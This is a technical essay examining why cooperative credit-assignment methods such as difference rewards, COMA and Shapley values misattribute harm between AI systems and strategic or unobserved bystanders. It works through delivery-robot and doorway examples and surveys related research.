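# Why cooperative credit assignment fails to attribute harm when bystanders are strategic or unobserved

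## Attributing harm between an AI system and the people around it

Attributing a harm means saying how much of it each actor caused. When a harm results from what several actors did at once, the injury alone doesn't show how much each one contributed.

Computer scientists have worked on a similar problem for more than twenty years. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error, often from a single numerical score for the whole team. Each program then needs an estimate of its own part in the result, so researchers use *credit assignment*, which divides a joint result into a share for each actor. Three methods recur in the literature. Difference rewards compare the team's result with the one it would have obtained had one agent taken a default action. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, which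 uses a learned predictor of future reward to make a similar comparison. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is an actor's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the actors could have joined.

Cooperative credit assignment methods were designed for teams. Other researchers have since used them to divide blame, and one might also try to use them to measure how much harm an AI system did to a *bystander*. A bystander is a person who is affected by the system and can also affect the outcome, but who is not part of the system's team and did not agree to its goals.

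How much of a harm is attributed to an AI system depends on what its action is compared with. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a tall SUV, causing minor injuries (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). Waymo stated that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact, and that its own peer-reviewed model showed a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Compared with that driver, the taxi spared the child a worse injury, but compared with a street with no taxi, it was responsible for the whole injury. Both comparisons use the same facts about the crash and differ only in the *reference action*, which is what an actor is assumed to have done in the imagined comparison case.

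### What the share is for

A designer may want to know the AI system's share of a harm in order to train that harm out of it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for fetching a box and will probably knock over a vase in its path. Designers cannot list every such object in advance, and a penalty on any change to the world would make the robot resist natural changes and changes that other people make. The paper therefore suggests comparing the future under the robot's actual behaviour with the future if it had acted very passively, for instance by standing still, so as to leave "only changes attributable to the agent's intervention". This makes harm attribution part of the training penalty. The paper also warns that standing still is not always passive, since a robot carrying a heavy box may do damage by stopping,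 and that side effects are a proxy for the real concern, which is harm to the interests of others, including humans. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) builds on this last point by counting as negative side effects only those that impede the future wellbeing or agency of other agents.

An auditor starts from a system that already runs. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines systems in which several language models work together in different roles, and scores each role by how the whole system changes when someone removes or alters it. In a medical system, agents that improved diagnostic accuracy could lower the system's score for ethical behaviour. Intervening on the counterproductive roles raised the ethics score while accuracy held steady. The paper cautions that an agent's score depends on the intervention and the quantity measured,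 so no agent has a universal importance.

Accidents involving delivery robots also raise questions of responsibility in the ordinary sense. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports a suit over a robot that allegedly struck and injured the plaintiff repeatedly, and a New Jersey cyclist's plan to sue over another alleged collision. *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record's online register of incidents, describes a robot that went onto a crossing in Tallinn against a red light on 26 October 2026. A city bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. The transport company said up to nine people were injured. Starship blamed the misread signal on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. *Delivery Robot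 Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) names the robot as the cause, but the injuries also resulted from the driver's choice to brake hard, and a judge or an insurer would have to decide how that choice affects the robot's share of responsibility.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants to judge who had caused a harm in chains of events involving a human and an AI system. When the researchers swapped the two roles, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even where both performed the same action. Intuition is a poor substitute for a method if it varies with the kind of actor when the conduct is the same. This makes it appealing to calculate each actor's share of the harm without regard to whether the actor is human or AI.

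### A robot and a pedestrian

In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot on a shared pavement goes Fast or Slow, and a pedestrian who sees it coming is Careful or Careless. Being careful (stopping, looking, giving up the direct route) lowers her payoff by 3, whatever the robot does. The robot's operator gains 10 when the robot goes Fast and 2 when it goes Slow. Harm, care and gain share the same unit. Expected harm is the average over many such meetings, so it includes both a small chance of a broken leg and a larger chance of a bruise.

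| Robot | Pedestrian | Expected harm to pedestrian | Her cost of care | Her total loss | Operator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Careless | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fast | Careful | 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Slow | Careless | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Slow | Careful | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The bystander takes care only when the robot is fast. Taking care adds 3 to her loss, but it reduces the harm from a fast robot from 10 to 4, so her total loss falls from 10 to 7. With a slow robot, care reduces the harm only from 3 to 1, so her total loss would rise from 3 to 4. Game theorists call her *strategic* because she chooses based on what the other actor will do.

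The operator gains more from Fast than from Slow and bears none of the harm unless it is held liable. It therefore chooses Fast, and the pedestrian chooses Careful, which results in a harm of 4. The attribution problem is to determine how much of that harm is due to the robot.

### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is whatever about the world affects what happens next, such as where the robot and the pedestrian are, how wide the pavement is, and whether it is wet. An *action* is one actor's choice at one moment, such as Fast. A *policy* is the rule an actor uses to choose actions. It may involve chance, as in "go Fast nine times in ten when the pavement looks empty." The pedestrian's policy, shown in the table, is to be Careful when the robot goes Fast and Careless when it goes Slow.

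The *joint action* is the list of what every actor does at one moment, here Fast/Careful. A *reward* is the number received after a joint action in a given state. Actions also have later consequences, so an agent tries to maximize the *return*, the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones usually counting for less. If the only rewards are 10 now and 10 at the next step, and each step of delay shrinks a reward by a tenth, the return is 10 + 9 = 19. A *critic* is a learned function that predicts the return from a joint action in a given state. COMA trains a critic and uses it to estimate the return a different action would have produced.

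In a team, every agent receives the same *team reward*. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) treats this shared reward function as the defining feature of a cooperative problem. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the video game StarCraft, where each learning agent controlled one unit and all agents shared one reward.

### Why credit assignment looks like the right tool

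Attributing harm seems to match cooperative credit assignment, with harm in place of reward. In both, several actors take a joint action that produces a single number, and the task is to divide that number among them.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) applies credit assignment directly to harm. Its warehouse robots are harmless one at a time, but several of them carrying large shelves through the same narrow corridor block it for human workers. A central monitor computes one joint penalty for the blockage. An algorithm named RECON then divides the penalty into a "blame" value for each robot, based on how much lower the penalty could have been had that robot carried, say, a smaller box. Each robot replans using its own penalty.

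Others use the same methods to find out why a system failed. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines Shapley values with a test of whether the task would have succeeded had a given agent performed normally. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes scoring language-model agents by their part in an observed output as credit assignment. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) reports that Shapley values successfully estimate each agent's contribution in cooperative games, and suggests that the results could matter for "ethical and responsible" decisions by AI systems. The methods are also still used for their original purpose, as in *CASI* (2026), which builds on them to train language-model agents that retrieve documents.

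In all of this work the actors among whom the credit or blame is divided are artificial agents on one team. The methods rest on four assumptions that suit such a team:

1. All the actors share one reward, a single number that scores the joint action.
2. Every group of actors has a *coalition value*, the result assigned to that group on the supposition that only its members take part.
3. Whoever computes the shares can observe the joint action, including what each of the other actors did.
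4. The agents train together under one designer, often in a simulator, with information that they will not have when they later act on their own.

No method depends equally on all four. Only the Shapley value needs a value for every group, while COMA depends most on centralized training because its critic takes all the agents' actions as input.

### Credit for learning and shares of blame

A training signal can teach an agent well without accurately measuring what the agent did. Learning requires better actions to score higher than worse ones. Suppose the pedestrian is Careful and the robot's training signal is the negative of the harm, which is −4 for Fast and −1 for Slow. Adding 50 to both gives 46 and 49. The robot still learns that Slow is better by 3, but 46 is meaningless as a measure of its share of the harm.

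Credit assignment deliberately uses the freedom to choose a comparison. Foerster and colleagues explain that any action that improves an agent's difference reward also improves the team's reward, because the amount subtracted from the team reward does not depend on that agent's action. When the other agents are also experimenting, their choices make the team reward a noisy guide to any one agent's contribution, and subtracting a good comparison removes much of that noise. Foerster and colleagues also show that the comparison COMA uses has zero expected effect on the direction of learning. A designer can thus pick whatever comparison makes training fastest, but the choice matters a great deal to a person who has to pay for a share of an injury.

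In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) connect their work to credit assignment, but say that its purpose is to evaluate agents' contributions, "ideally in a fair and interpretable manner", rather than to help agents learn. The blame they divide among the agents is the difference between the best return the team could have achieved and the return it did achieve. They propose that the shares should not add up to more than this shortfall, that an agent that contributed nothing to it should get no blame, and that an investigator's uncertainty about how the agents behave should never raise anyone's blame. They name the last condition after Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. A training signal can do without these conditions. Unbiased errors in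 training tend to average out over thousands of repetitions, whereas a person or company usually receives a share of blame only once.

RECON assigns blame in order to train robots, and its shares can differ from what each robot could have prevented. Suppose two robots incur a joint penalty of 4, where the largest possible penalty is 10. One robot could have reduced the penalty to 0, and the other could not have reduced it at all. RECON's formula starts every robot from a positive base to keep the shares in a workable range, so it gives the first robot about 2.3 and the second about 1.7. The second robot receives more than two fifths of the blame for a penalty it could not have reduced. Rustagi and Saisubramanian judge the method by what happens after the robots replan, and it does well on that test. In a trial with two small wheeled robots, a version of RECON cut the share of harmful states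 they encountered from about 40 percent to about 10, while a version of the difference reward cut it only to about 39. Fewer side effects is the right test of a training signal, but it is not evidence that either robot's share of the blame was correct.

Results from Ma and colleagues support the same conclusion. At best, their method found the step that caused a failure 36.2 percent of the time, well above earlier methods but still wrong in most cases. By their own measurements, the repairs it suggested still raised task success by 22.4 percent on average. The method is therefore useful for debugging but not accurate enough to establish fault.

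*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compares ways to credit agents for each turn of a joint task. It recommends the Shapley value where fairness is paramount and the budget allows, and difference rewards where precision and efficiency matter. This advice covers agents on one team with a common result to divide. In the pavement case, a designer who only wants a gentler robot needs a signal that favours Slow by a sensible margin. Someone who must say how much of the 4 belongs to the robot needs a figure that the operator and the pedestrian can both check, calculated against a baseline that can be defended.

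## How difference rewards, COMA and Shapley values divide credit

All three methods assign one actor the difference between the actual result and an imagined one. The methods vary in which imagined result they use.

The formulas all use s for the state, u for the joint action and r(s, u) for the resulting team reward. For an agent a, uₐ is its own action and u₋ₐ is the list of everyone else's actions. In the pavement example, a is the robot, uₐ is Fast and u₋ₐ is Careful. A designer training a robot would enter harm as a negative reward, but the examples here keep harm positive. A share of 3 therefore means that the actor added 3 units of harm, and a negative share means that it prevented some.

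### Difference rewards

The difference reward of agent a is

Dₐ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ₐ, cₐ))

where cₐ is a default action that the designer chooses in advance. The first term scores what happened. The second scores the same scene with agent a doing cₐ and everyone else doing exactly what they did. Foerster and colleagues trace the idea to work that Wolpert and Tumer published in 2002.

For Fast/Careful, with Slow as the robot's default, the table gives 4 for the first term and 1 for the second, so the robot's difference reward is 4 − 1 = 3. The second term keeps the pedestrian Careful, although she would have been Careless beside a slow robot.

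With Careless as the pedestrian's default, the formula also gives her a number, 4 − 10 = −6, since her care prevented 6 units of harm. The two numbers sum to −3, while the harm was 4. They need not add up to the harm, because each measures the effect of changing one actor's action alone. Difference rewards can rank an agent's possible actions, but they don't divide a total among agents.

The robot's difference also depends on its default action. If the default is to stay in the depot, where it harms nobody, the difference is 4. If the default is Fast, the difference is 0. Foerster and colleagues say it is generally unclear how to choose the default.

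Several of the four assumptions correspond to particular symbols. The shared reward is r, and the observed joint action enters as u₋ₐ, because computing the second term requires knowing what the other agents did. The second term also requires a reward for a situation that never occurred, which must come from a simulator or a model of the reward. A simulator needs one extra run per agent, so a team of fifty needs fifty extra runs for every step.

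Some research environments have simulators that can be reset to any state and replayed with the same random events. Foerster and colleagues point out that this is impossible in StarCraft, "as in the real world". Other researchers had replaced the simulator with a learned approximation of the reward, but the user still had to supply a default action. In the pavement example, the table replaces the simulator by listing a harm of 1 for Slow/Careful, a combination that this pedestrian would never produce.

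### COMA

COMA is an *actor-critic* method, which means that it trains two kinds of function together. Each agent has an actor, its policy, which sees only what that agent sees. The critic, which the designer discards after training, sees the state and everybody's actions, and Q(s, u) is its prediction. COMA credits agent a with

Aₐ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πₐ(u′ₐ | τₐ) Q(s, (u₋ₐ, u′ₐ))

The sum runs over every action u′ₐ available to agent a, and πₐ(u′ₐ | τₐ) is the probability that its policy gives to that action after τₐ, its history of observations and actions. The subtracted sum, called the *baseline*, is the return the critic would expect if agent a redrew its action from its policy while the others' actions stayed the same. COMA thus uses the agent's own policy in place of a default action chosen by the designer.

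Suppose the robot goes Fast half the time, the pedestrian is Careful, and nothing happens after this step, so Q is the expected harm. The baseline is the average of 4 for Fast and 1 for Slow, which is 2.5. Going Fast gets 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, and going Slow would get 1 − 2.5 = −1.5.

A robot that goes Fast nine times in ten has a baseline of 3.7, so each Fast gets only 0.3. A robot that always goes Fast gets 0. This helps in training, and Foerster and colleagues say COMA learns more steadily than one of its rivals partly because the corrections shrink as the policy settles. But it is a perverse way to divide harm, because the more consistently a robot goes Fast, the less of each injury the formula assigns to it.

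The pavement example shows why this baseline doesn't bias learning. Let p be the probability that the robot goes Fast. The learning algorithm samples an action and multiplies its score by a factor to estimate how fast harm rises with p. The factor is the derivative, with respect to p, of the logarithm of the sampled action's probability, which is 1/p for Fast and −1/(1 − p) for Slow. At p = ½, the factors are 2 and −2.

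Without a baseline, a sampled Fast gives 4 × 2 = 8 and a sampled Slow gives 1 × (−2) = −2. Their average is 3, which is correct because harm rises from 1 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1. With the baseline of 2.5, Fast gives 1.5 × 2 = 3 and Slow gives −1.5 × (−2) = 3, so each sample gives the correct value on its own.

Subtracting the same number from both scores leaves the average unchanged because the two factors average to zero. Foerster and colleagues prove this for any number of actions. An agent's action probabilities always sum to 1, so a change in policy raises some of them by exactly as much as it lowers the rest. A baseline that is the same for all of the agent's actions therefore does not affect the average.

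The baseline may depend on the other agents' actions but not on the agent's own sampled action. The proof therefore assumes that the agents choose independently at each step, given what each has seen so far. A pedestrian who sees the robot speed up and reacts within the same step violates this assumption. If she reacts at a later step, the proof still holds, because the critic's prediction covers later steps and can include her reaction if the critic has learned it.

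Like the difference reward, COMA depends on the shared reward and the observed joint action. During centralized training, its critic learns Q(s, u) from what the whole team does under its current policies. Amato points out that a critic given only the state is wrong in principle when the agents have partial views, and that it should take their joint history as input.

COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each action of the agent in question, so a single pass through the network gives all the values needed to compute the baseline. With five agents and ten actions each, this critic has ten outputs. A critic with a separate output for each joint action would need 100,000, which would make it too large to train.

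The StarCraft test consisted of four small battles in which each unit could see only as far as it could shoot. The shared reward was the damage the team inflicted minus half the damage it took, with bonuses for kills and for winning. COMA won an average of 87, 81, 82 and 47 percent of its games in the four battles. An otherwise similar method with an ordinary baseline, an estimate of the state's overall value, won 83, 71, 76 and 39 percent. The enemy units caused the damage the team took, but they were part of the environment and received no share of the blame. Amato writes that COMA has been very influential but that few people use it now because newer methods tend to perform better.

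Xiao, Lyu and Amato (2021), in *Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that COMA scores an agent's action only against the particular actions its teammates happened to take, a weakness that also affects attribution. In the pavement example, a robot that goes Fast half the time gets a credit of 1.5 for going Fast past a Careful pedestrian. Past a Careless one, the baseline is the average of 10 and 3, so the same action gets 10 − 6.5 = 3.5. This makes the credit noisy while teammates are still experimenting. Xiao, Lyu and Amato instead give each agent its own critic, which values an action averaged over what the others might do. If the pedestrian were Careful half the time whatever the robot did, the credit for going Fast would be 2.5.

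### When every difference is zero

Two delivery robots have stopped in a narrow doorway. Either one alone would block it completely, causing 10 units of harm to the people who need to get through, and the two together also cause 10. If robot A had stayed away, the harm would still have been 10, so with "stay away" as the default its difference reward is 10 − 10 = 0. The same is true of robot B. A's credit under COMA is also 0, because the baseline averages over A's possible actions while B stays in the doorway, and the harm is 10 for every one of them. Philosophers and lawyers call such a harm *overdetermined*, and here both methods assign none of it to the two robots that caused it.

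The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, handles this case by looking at smaller groups as well. It needs a function v that assigns a coalition value to every group of actors. The share of actor i, in a set N of n actors, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of actors in S. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first bracket is a weight equal to the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two actors, both weights are ½. With three, the weight is ⅓ for the empty group, ⅙ for each group of one and ⅓ for the group of two.

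In the doorway, v is 0 for no robots and 10 for A alone, for B alone and for both. If A joins first, it adds 10 − 0 = 10. If it joins after B, it adds 10 − 10 = 0. A's share is the average, 5, and by the same steps B's share is also 5.

The usual case for dividing things this way rests on four properties, or axioms:

- Under *efficiency*, the shares add up to v(N) minus the value of the empty group. In the doorway, 5 + 5 = 10.
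- *Symmetry* means that two actors who add the same amount to every group get the same share, as A and B do.
- A *null player*, who adds nothing to any group, gets nothing. A third robot parked round the corner would have a share of 0.
- *Additivity* concerns results with several parts. If the robots cause both delay and noise, each one's share of the total is its share of the delay plus its share of the noise.

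Shapley's formula is the only rule that satisfies all four. An auditor who accepts them, and accepts v, has no further choice to make.

The shares therefore depend on v, which is again a single reward function shared by all actors. It has one entry for each subset of actors, which means 4 entries for two actors, 1,024 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. The formula includes only whether each actor takes part, not what the actor does, so somebody has to decide what an absent actor does. "Parked in the depot" is a natural answer for a delivery robot, but the answer is much less clear for a pedestrian, and different answers change the shares.

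The difference reward Dₐ is one part of this calculation. If "absent" means "takes the default action", Dₐ equals what agent a adds when it joins last. In the narrow doorway, the first robot to join adds all the harm, so the last adds none and Dₐ is zero for every robot. If the doorway is wider and takes two robots to block, the first adds none and the second adds all of it.

| Doorway | Harm, no robots | Harm, A alone | Harm, B alone | Harm, both | Each robot's difference | Each robot's Shapley share |
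|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: either robot blocks it | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wide: only both block it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

In the wide doorway the differences add up to 20, twice the harm. The Shapley shares always add up to 10, but they are the same in both rows, so you can't tell from a share of 5 whether moving one robot would have helped. Moving one robot would have prevented all of the harm in the wide doorway and none of it in the narrow one.

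The Shapley share can still be useful for training in the narrow case. A difference reward gives neither robot a reason to move. Under the Shapley rule, a robot that moves away becomes a null player, so its share falls from 5 to 0 although the door is still blocked. The other robot's share then rises to 10, so it also gains by moving. The drawback is that the share of the robot that stayed doubles even though it did nothing different.

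### Sempere's case for Shapley values

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues for using Shapley values instead of simple counterfactuals, which are the value of the world with an actor minus its value without that actor. Writing about charitable giving, he objects that simple counterfactuals can add up to any amount. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so on the simple measure neither made any difference, while the Shapley value gives each half of the credit. In one example involving harm, ten people copy and publish GPT-2, an early language model, and the first publication does all the damage, a loss of 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual damage is 0 because the other nine would have published anyway, but each person's Shapley share is 1 million.

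He also argues that the choice of measure affects what people do. Two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a project worth 15, or separately fund two projects worth 10 each. Each donor can claim a counterfactual impact of 15 for the joint project, because it would fail without either of them, so donors who maximize counterfactual impact choose it and produce 15 in total instead of 20. Their Shapley shares would be 7.5 in the joint project and 10 in the separate ones, so donors who maximize Shapley value choose the better outcome. A designer wants a training signal to have the same effect, but this depends on the parties caring about the same total, as they do in all his examples, and a robot's operator and a pedestrian do not.

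Sempere expects indifference to order to be the most controversial property, and accidents give some reason to agree. If one robot blocks the narrow doorway and another pulls up behind it, both get the same 5, and some people will think the first robot should bear more.

He also acknowledges that Shapley shares depend on how the actors are counted. In his example, a state government vaccinates 3 million people and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. With the government counted as one actor, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government is instead counted as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, although nobody has acted differently.

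The same weakness appears in the narrow doorway example. Suppose that robot B would not have been there without both a hardware maker and a software company, and an auditor counts the companies as two actors in place of robot B. Robot A's share rises from 5 to 6.67, and the companies get 1.67 each, for a total of 3.33 compared with robot B's 5. A firm could therefore cut its share of a harm by dividing itself into parts. The axioms don't prevent this because they don't specify who counts as one actor.

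### The same steps in recent systems

Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) build on these formulas in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, which trains simulated robots, including pairs of robotic hands. A learned critic estimates what an agent's action adds to the actions of a group of teammates, and the algorithm averages these estimates over randomly sampled groups to avoid computing every coalition value. It shares half of the team's value equally and divides the other half by Shapley value, like a base salary plus a bonus. The equal half keeps training stable, and the method outperformed the methods it was compared with in three sets of simulated tasks.

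The equal half also loses the null-player property. With robots A and B in the narrow doorway and robot C round the corner, C would get a third of 5, or about 1.67, for a blockage it had no part in. Ding and colleagues prove that their split is stable, meaning no group of agents would do better by leaving the team, but the proof assumes that an actor always adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. The narrow doorway violates that assumption because the second robot adds nothing. If harm counts as a negative reward, the wide doorway violates it instead.

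Teams of language-model agents leave a transcript, which makes it easy to delete one agent's messages, keep the rest, and score the result again. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a pair of models on mathematics problems. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it answers alone. If the Solver is right either way, the Thinker gets 0, and if the Thinker talks the Solver out of a correct answer, its credit is negative.

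This is a difference reward with silence as the default action. Li and colleagues prove that it doesn't bias learning under a condition like COMA's, that the answer the Solver gives on its own must not depend on what the Thinker wrote in that run. They define no such difference for the Solver, because without the Solver there would be no answer to score. On their main test, the method beat a plain shared reward by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for each of four models. On another test, one of those models dropped from 57.5 to 45 percent, and Li and colleagues don't claim that their credit allocation is best everywhere.

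*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method whose full name includes "Shapley", in which a planner divides a question into subtasks for worker agents. The paper states the full Shapley formula but treats computing it for every agent as intractable. Instead, SHARP credits each worker with the score of the run (1 for a correct final answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the score after it masks that worker and leaves the other agents and their interactions in place. This counts only what the worker adds when it joins last, so it is in effect a difference reward, and it would give each robot 0 in the narrow doorway. The planner's credit is a scaled average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero.

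SHARP works well as a training method. It averaged 32.56 over four question-answering benchmarks, against 30.81 for the best earlier multi-agent system. Its credit values are harder to interpret as a record of who contributed. After training, 12.96 percent of the workers had positive credit and 4.40 percent had negative credit, which leaves about 83 percent at zero. The paper suggests that much activity in such systems could be redundant or neutral. But some of those zeros may come from overdetermination. If two workers find the same necessary fact, masking either one alone changes nothing, while masking both would make the answer wrong.

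Lu and colleagues give a good reason to leave out one agent at a time rather than use Shapley values and related methods that evaluate many groups. Leaving out one at a time was as good at finding the agents that a system most depended on, and it used between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer resources. But their other results raise doubts about what removal measures. Removing an agent that coordinates the rest can stop the whole system from running. If the auditor then scores the broken system as zero, the coordinator's credit combines its role in keeping the system running with whatever it contributed to the task.

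A shortcut is to have a language model predict what would happen without an agent, instead of removing the agent and rerunning the task. Lu and colleagues tested this on PlanCraft, a Minecraft planning benchmark. The predictions differed from real runs in 30 to 52 percent of cases, and in most of these errors the model predicted success but the reduced team failed. A more capable judge model was not consistently more accurate.

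*The Trace Is the State* (2026) explains that deleting an agent from a transcript also changes the input of every later agent that would have read its message, so the comparison measures the effect of the agent's presence and not of the particular message it sent. At any one point in the run, this shifts the credit for all the agent's possible messages by the same amount. Their ranking doesn't change, which is enough for learning. But the shift differs between agents and between points in the run, so it distorts comparisons of credit between agents, including those used to apportion blame.

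One way to deal with the later agents is to let them act again. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a full Shapley calculation for a team of a planner, a database agent and an analyst. To find the value of a group, the procedure replays the original transcript up to the first turn of a missing agent. From there, the agents in the group write new messages, and each missing agent follows a fixed baseline policy, such as doing nothing or handing over to a frozen reference model. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments. The shares add up to the team's full score only if a team of baseline agents scores zero, which may not be true if the baseline is a competent reference model.

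Yang and colleagues use Shapley values only when the team succeeds. A failed run scores 0, which leaves no total to divide, so for failures they look for the first mistaken step and train the agents to prefer a corrected one. Adapting their method to harm would require a score that keeps falling as the outcome gets worse.

Other methods replace a step with a new one instead of deleting it, which is closer to COMA. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents a tool that resamples one step of a run from the same policy and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, with a Shapley estimate for steps that interact. Its validation used artificial cases with known causes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes a method named C3 that replaces or removes single messages and gives more credit to the pivotal ones under a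 shared team reward. C3 needs more computation as the transcript gets longer and the number of messages grows.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the Shapley formula to a single agent, treating its successive actions as the players. To value a group of actions, the simulator replaces them with actions from a baseline policy. It keeps the original run's chance events wherever the new run still matches it and draws new ones where it does not. The baseline can be random behaviour, a fixed reference policy, or the agent's own policy, which the paper uses in training. The credits separated skill from luck in a test built for that purpose, giving zero to actions that could not have changed the outcome, even when the outcome was good. The designer still has to choose a default, but it is now a baseline policy instead of a single action.

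Replaying and resampling work on these teams because every member is software. *The Trace Is the State* distinguishes predicting the value of an alternative action from executing it, and notes that in a physical environment only prediction is possible once the moment has passed. The operator of the delivery robot could rerun the robot's software from its log with a different choice at the kerb, but would have to predict the pedestrian's half of the joint action.

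## People whose interests are not part of the team reward

Cooperative credit assignment assumes a shared reward. The operator and the pedestrian don't have one, since in Fast/Careful the operator gains 10 and the pedestrian loses 7. The simplest way to create a shared reward is to add the two results, as if the pedestrian were a member of the robot's team.

### Treating the pedestrian as a teammate

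The summed return is 10 − 7 = 3 for Fast/Careful and 2 − 4 = −2 for Slow/Careful. With Slow as the default, the robot's difference reward for going Fast is 3 − (−2) = 5. If the robot goes Fast half the time, COMA gives it 2.5 for going Fast. Both methods therefore reward the robot for the action that leaves the pedestrian 3 worse off.

Going Fast brings the operator 8 more and leaves the pedestrian 3 worse off, so the sum correctly shows a surplus of 5. In a team this does no damage, because every member shares the surplus. Here the operator keeps its 8 and the pedestrian bears her loss of 3. A payment to her of between 3 and 8 would leave both better off than under Slow/Careful, but the formula doesn't require it.

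A designer could multiply her losses by a weight w before adding them to the team reward. The credit for going Fast is then (10 − 7w) − (2 − 4w) = 8 − 3w, which is negative only when w is above 8/3 (about 2.67). Choosing w is a moral decision, because it sets how much a unit of her loss counts against a unit of the operator's income. Difference rewards, COMA and the Shapley value all take the reward as an input, so none of them can determine w.

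Watching her behaviour would not reveal the scale of her losses either. She takes care beside a fast robot because a loss of 7 is better than a loss of 10, and she would do the same if her losses were tripled to 21 and 30. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) makes this point about adding up reward functions in general. An observer can find a reward function that explains what a person does, but cannot tell it apart from a rescaled version. Yet doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest sum. On the pavement, Fast still has the higher total if her losses are doubled, but Slow does if they are tripled.

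Whether it makes sense to add up different people's gains and losses is an old dispute. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) explains that the plain utilitarian sum assumes utility can be compared between people, whereas scale-independent rules are usually motivated by the belief that it can't. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends such comparisons, while conceding that many modern economists reject them. Its unit is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, an idea it takes from the economist Francis Edgeworth. It adds the principle that a preference at least half of the people can feel should outweigh a contrary preference too faint for the other half to feel, and from this it derives an unweighted sum. This method might settle a conflict between two pedestrians, but a delivery company has no happiness to measure,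 so someone would first have to trace its extra 8 to particular customers, workers and shareholders.

Some AI researchers defend adding with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, an argument that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes and criticizes. One premise is that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, the AI system should too. Given this and some conditions on rational choice, the system's utility function must be a weighted combination of the individual ones. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and its unanimity premise doesn't rank Fast and Slow because the operator and the pedestrian disagree.

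Other rules for combining the two results give different credits. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls equal weighting "a modeling and normative choice" and notes that the average can be high even when the value for one party is low. One alternative scores an outcome by the value for its worst-off party, who is always the pedestrian here.

| Rule for combining the two results | Fast/Careful | Slow/Careful | Robot's credit for going Fast |
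|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Sum with her losses doubled | −4 | −6 | 2 |
| Sum with her losses tripled | −11 | −10 | −1 |
| Worst-off party only | −7 | −4 | −3 |

Bargaining theory offers a rule that doesn't depend on scale, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. If no agreement means no robot on the pavement, the pedestrian gains nothing from any arrangement that includes the robot, so the rule has no positive product to maximize. A designer can also keep the plain sum and limit what any one person may lose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes this approach, deriving rules that maximize total welfare subject to bounds on individual or group harm. Somebody still has to choose the limit, and the choice matters because a limit of 5 on the pedestrian's loss would forbid Fast/Careful however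 much the operator earned, while a limit of 8 would allow it.

### Using harm as the agreed number

A defender of credit assignment can answer that attribution needs only one number that everyone accepts as a measure of what happened, not shared goals. Two drivers who collide on their way to different places can agree on the repair bill and then argue about how to split it. Harm can be that number, as it was for the two robots in the doorway. The operator's income is then no longer part of the calculation, and the robot's difference is again 3 units of harm, whatever anyone thinks about w.

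*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility for a joint outcome among agents that may have their own payoffs. An agent's share does not fall when its influence increases.

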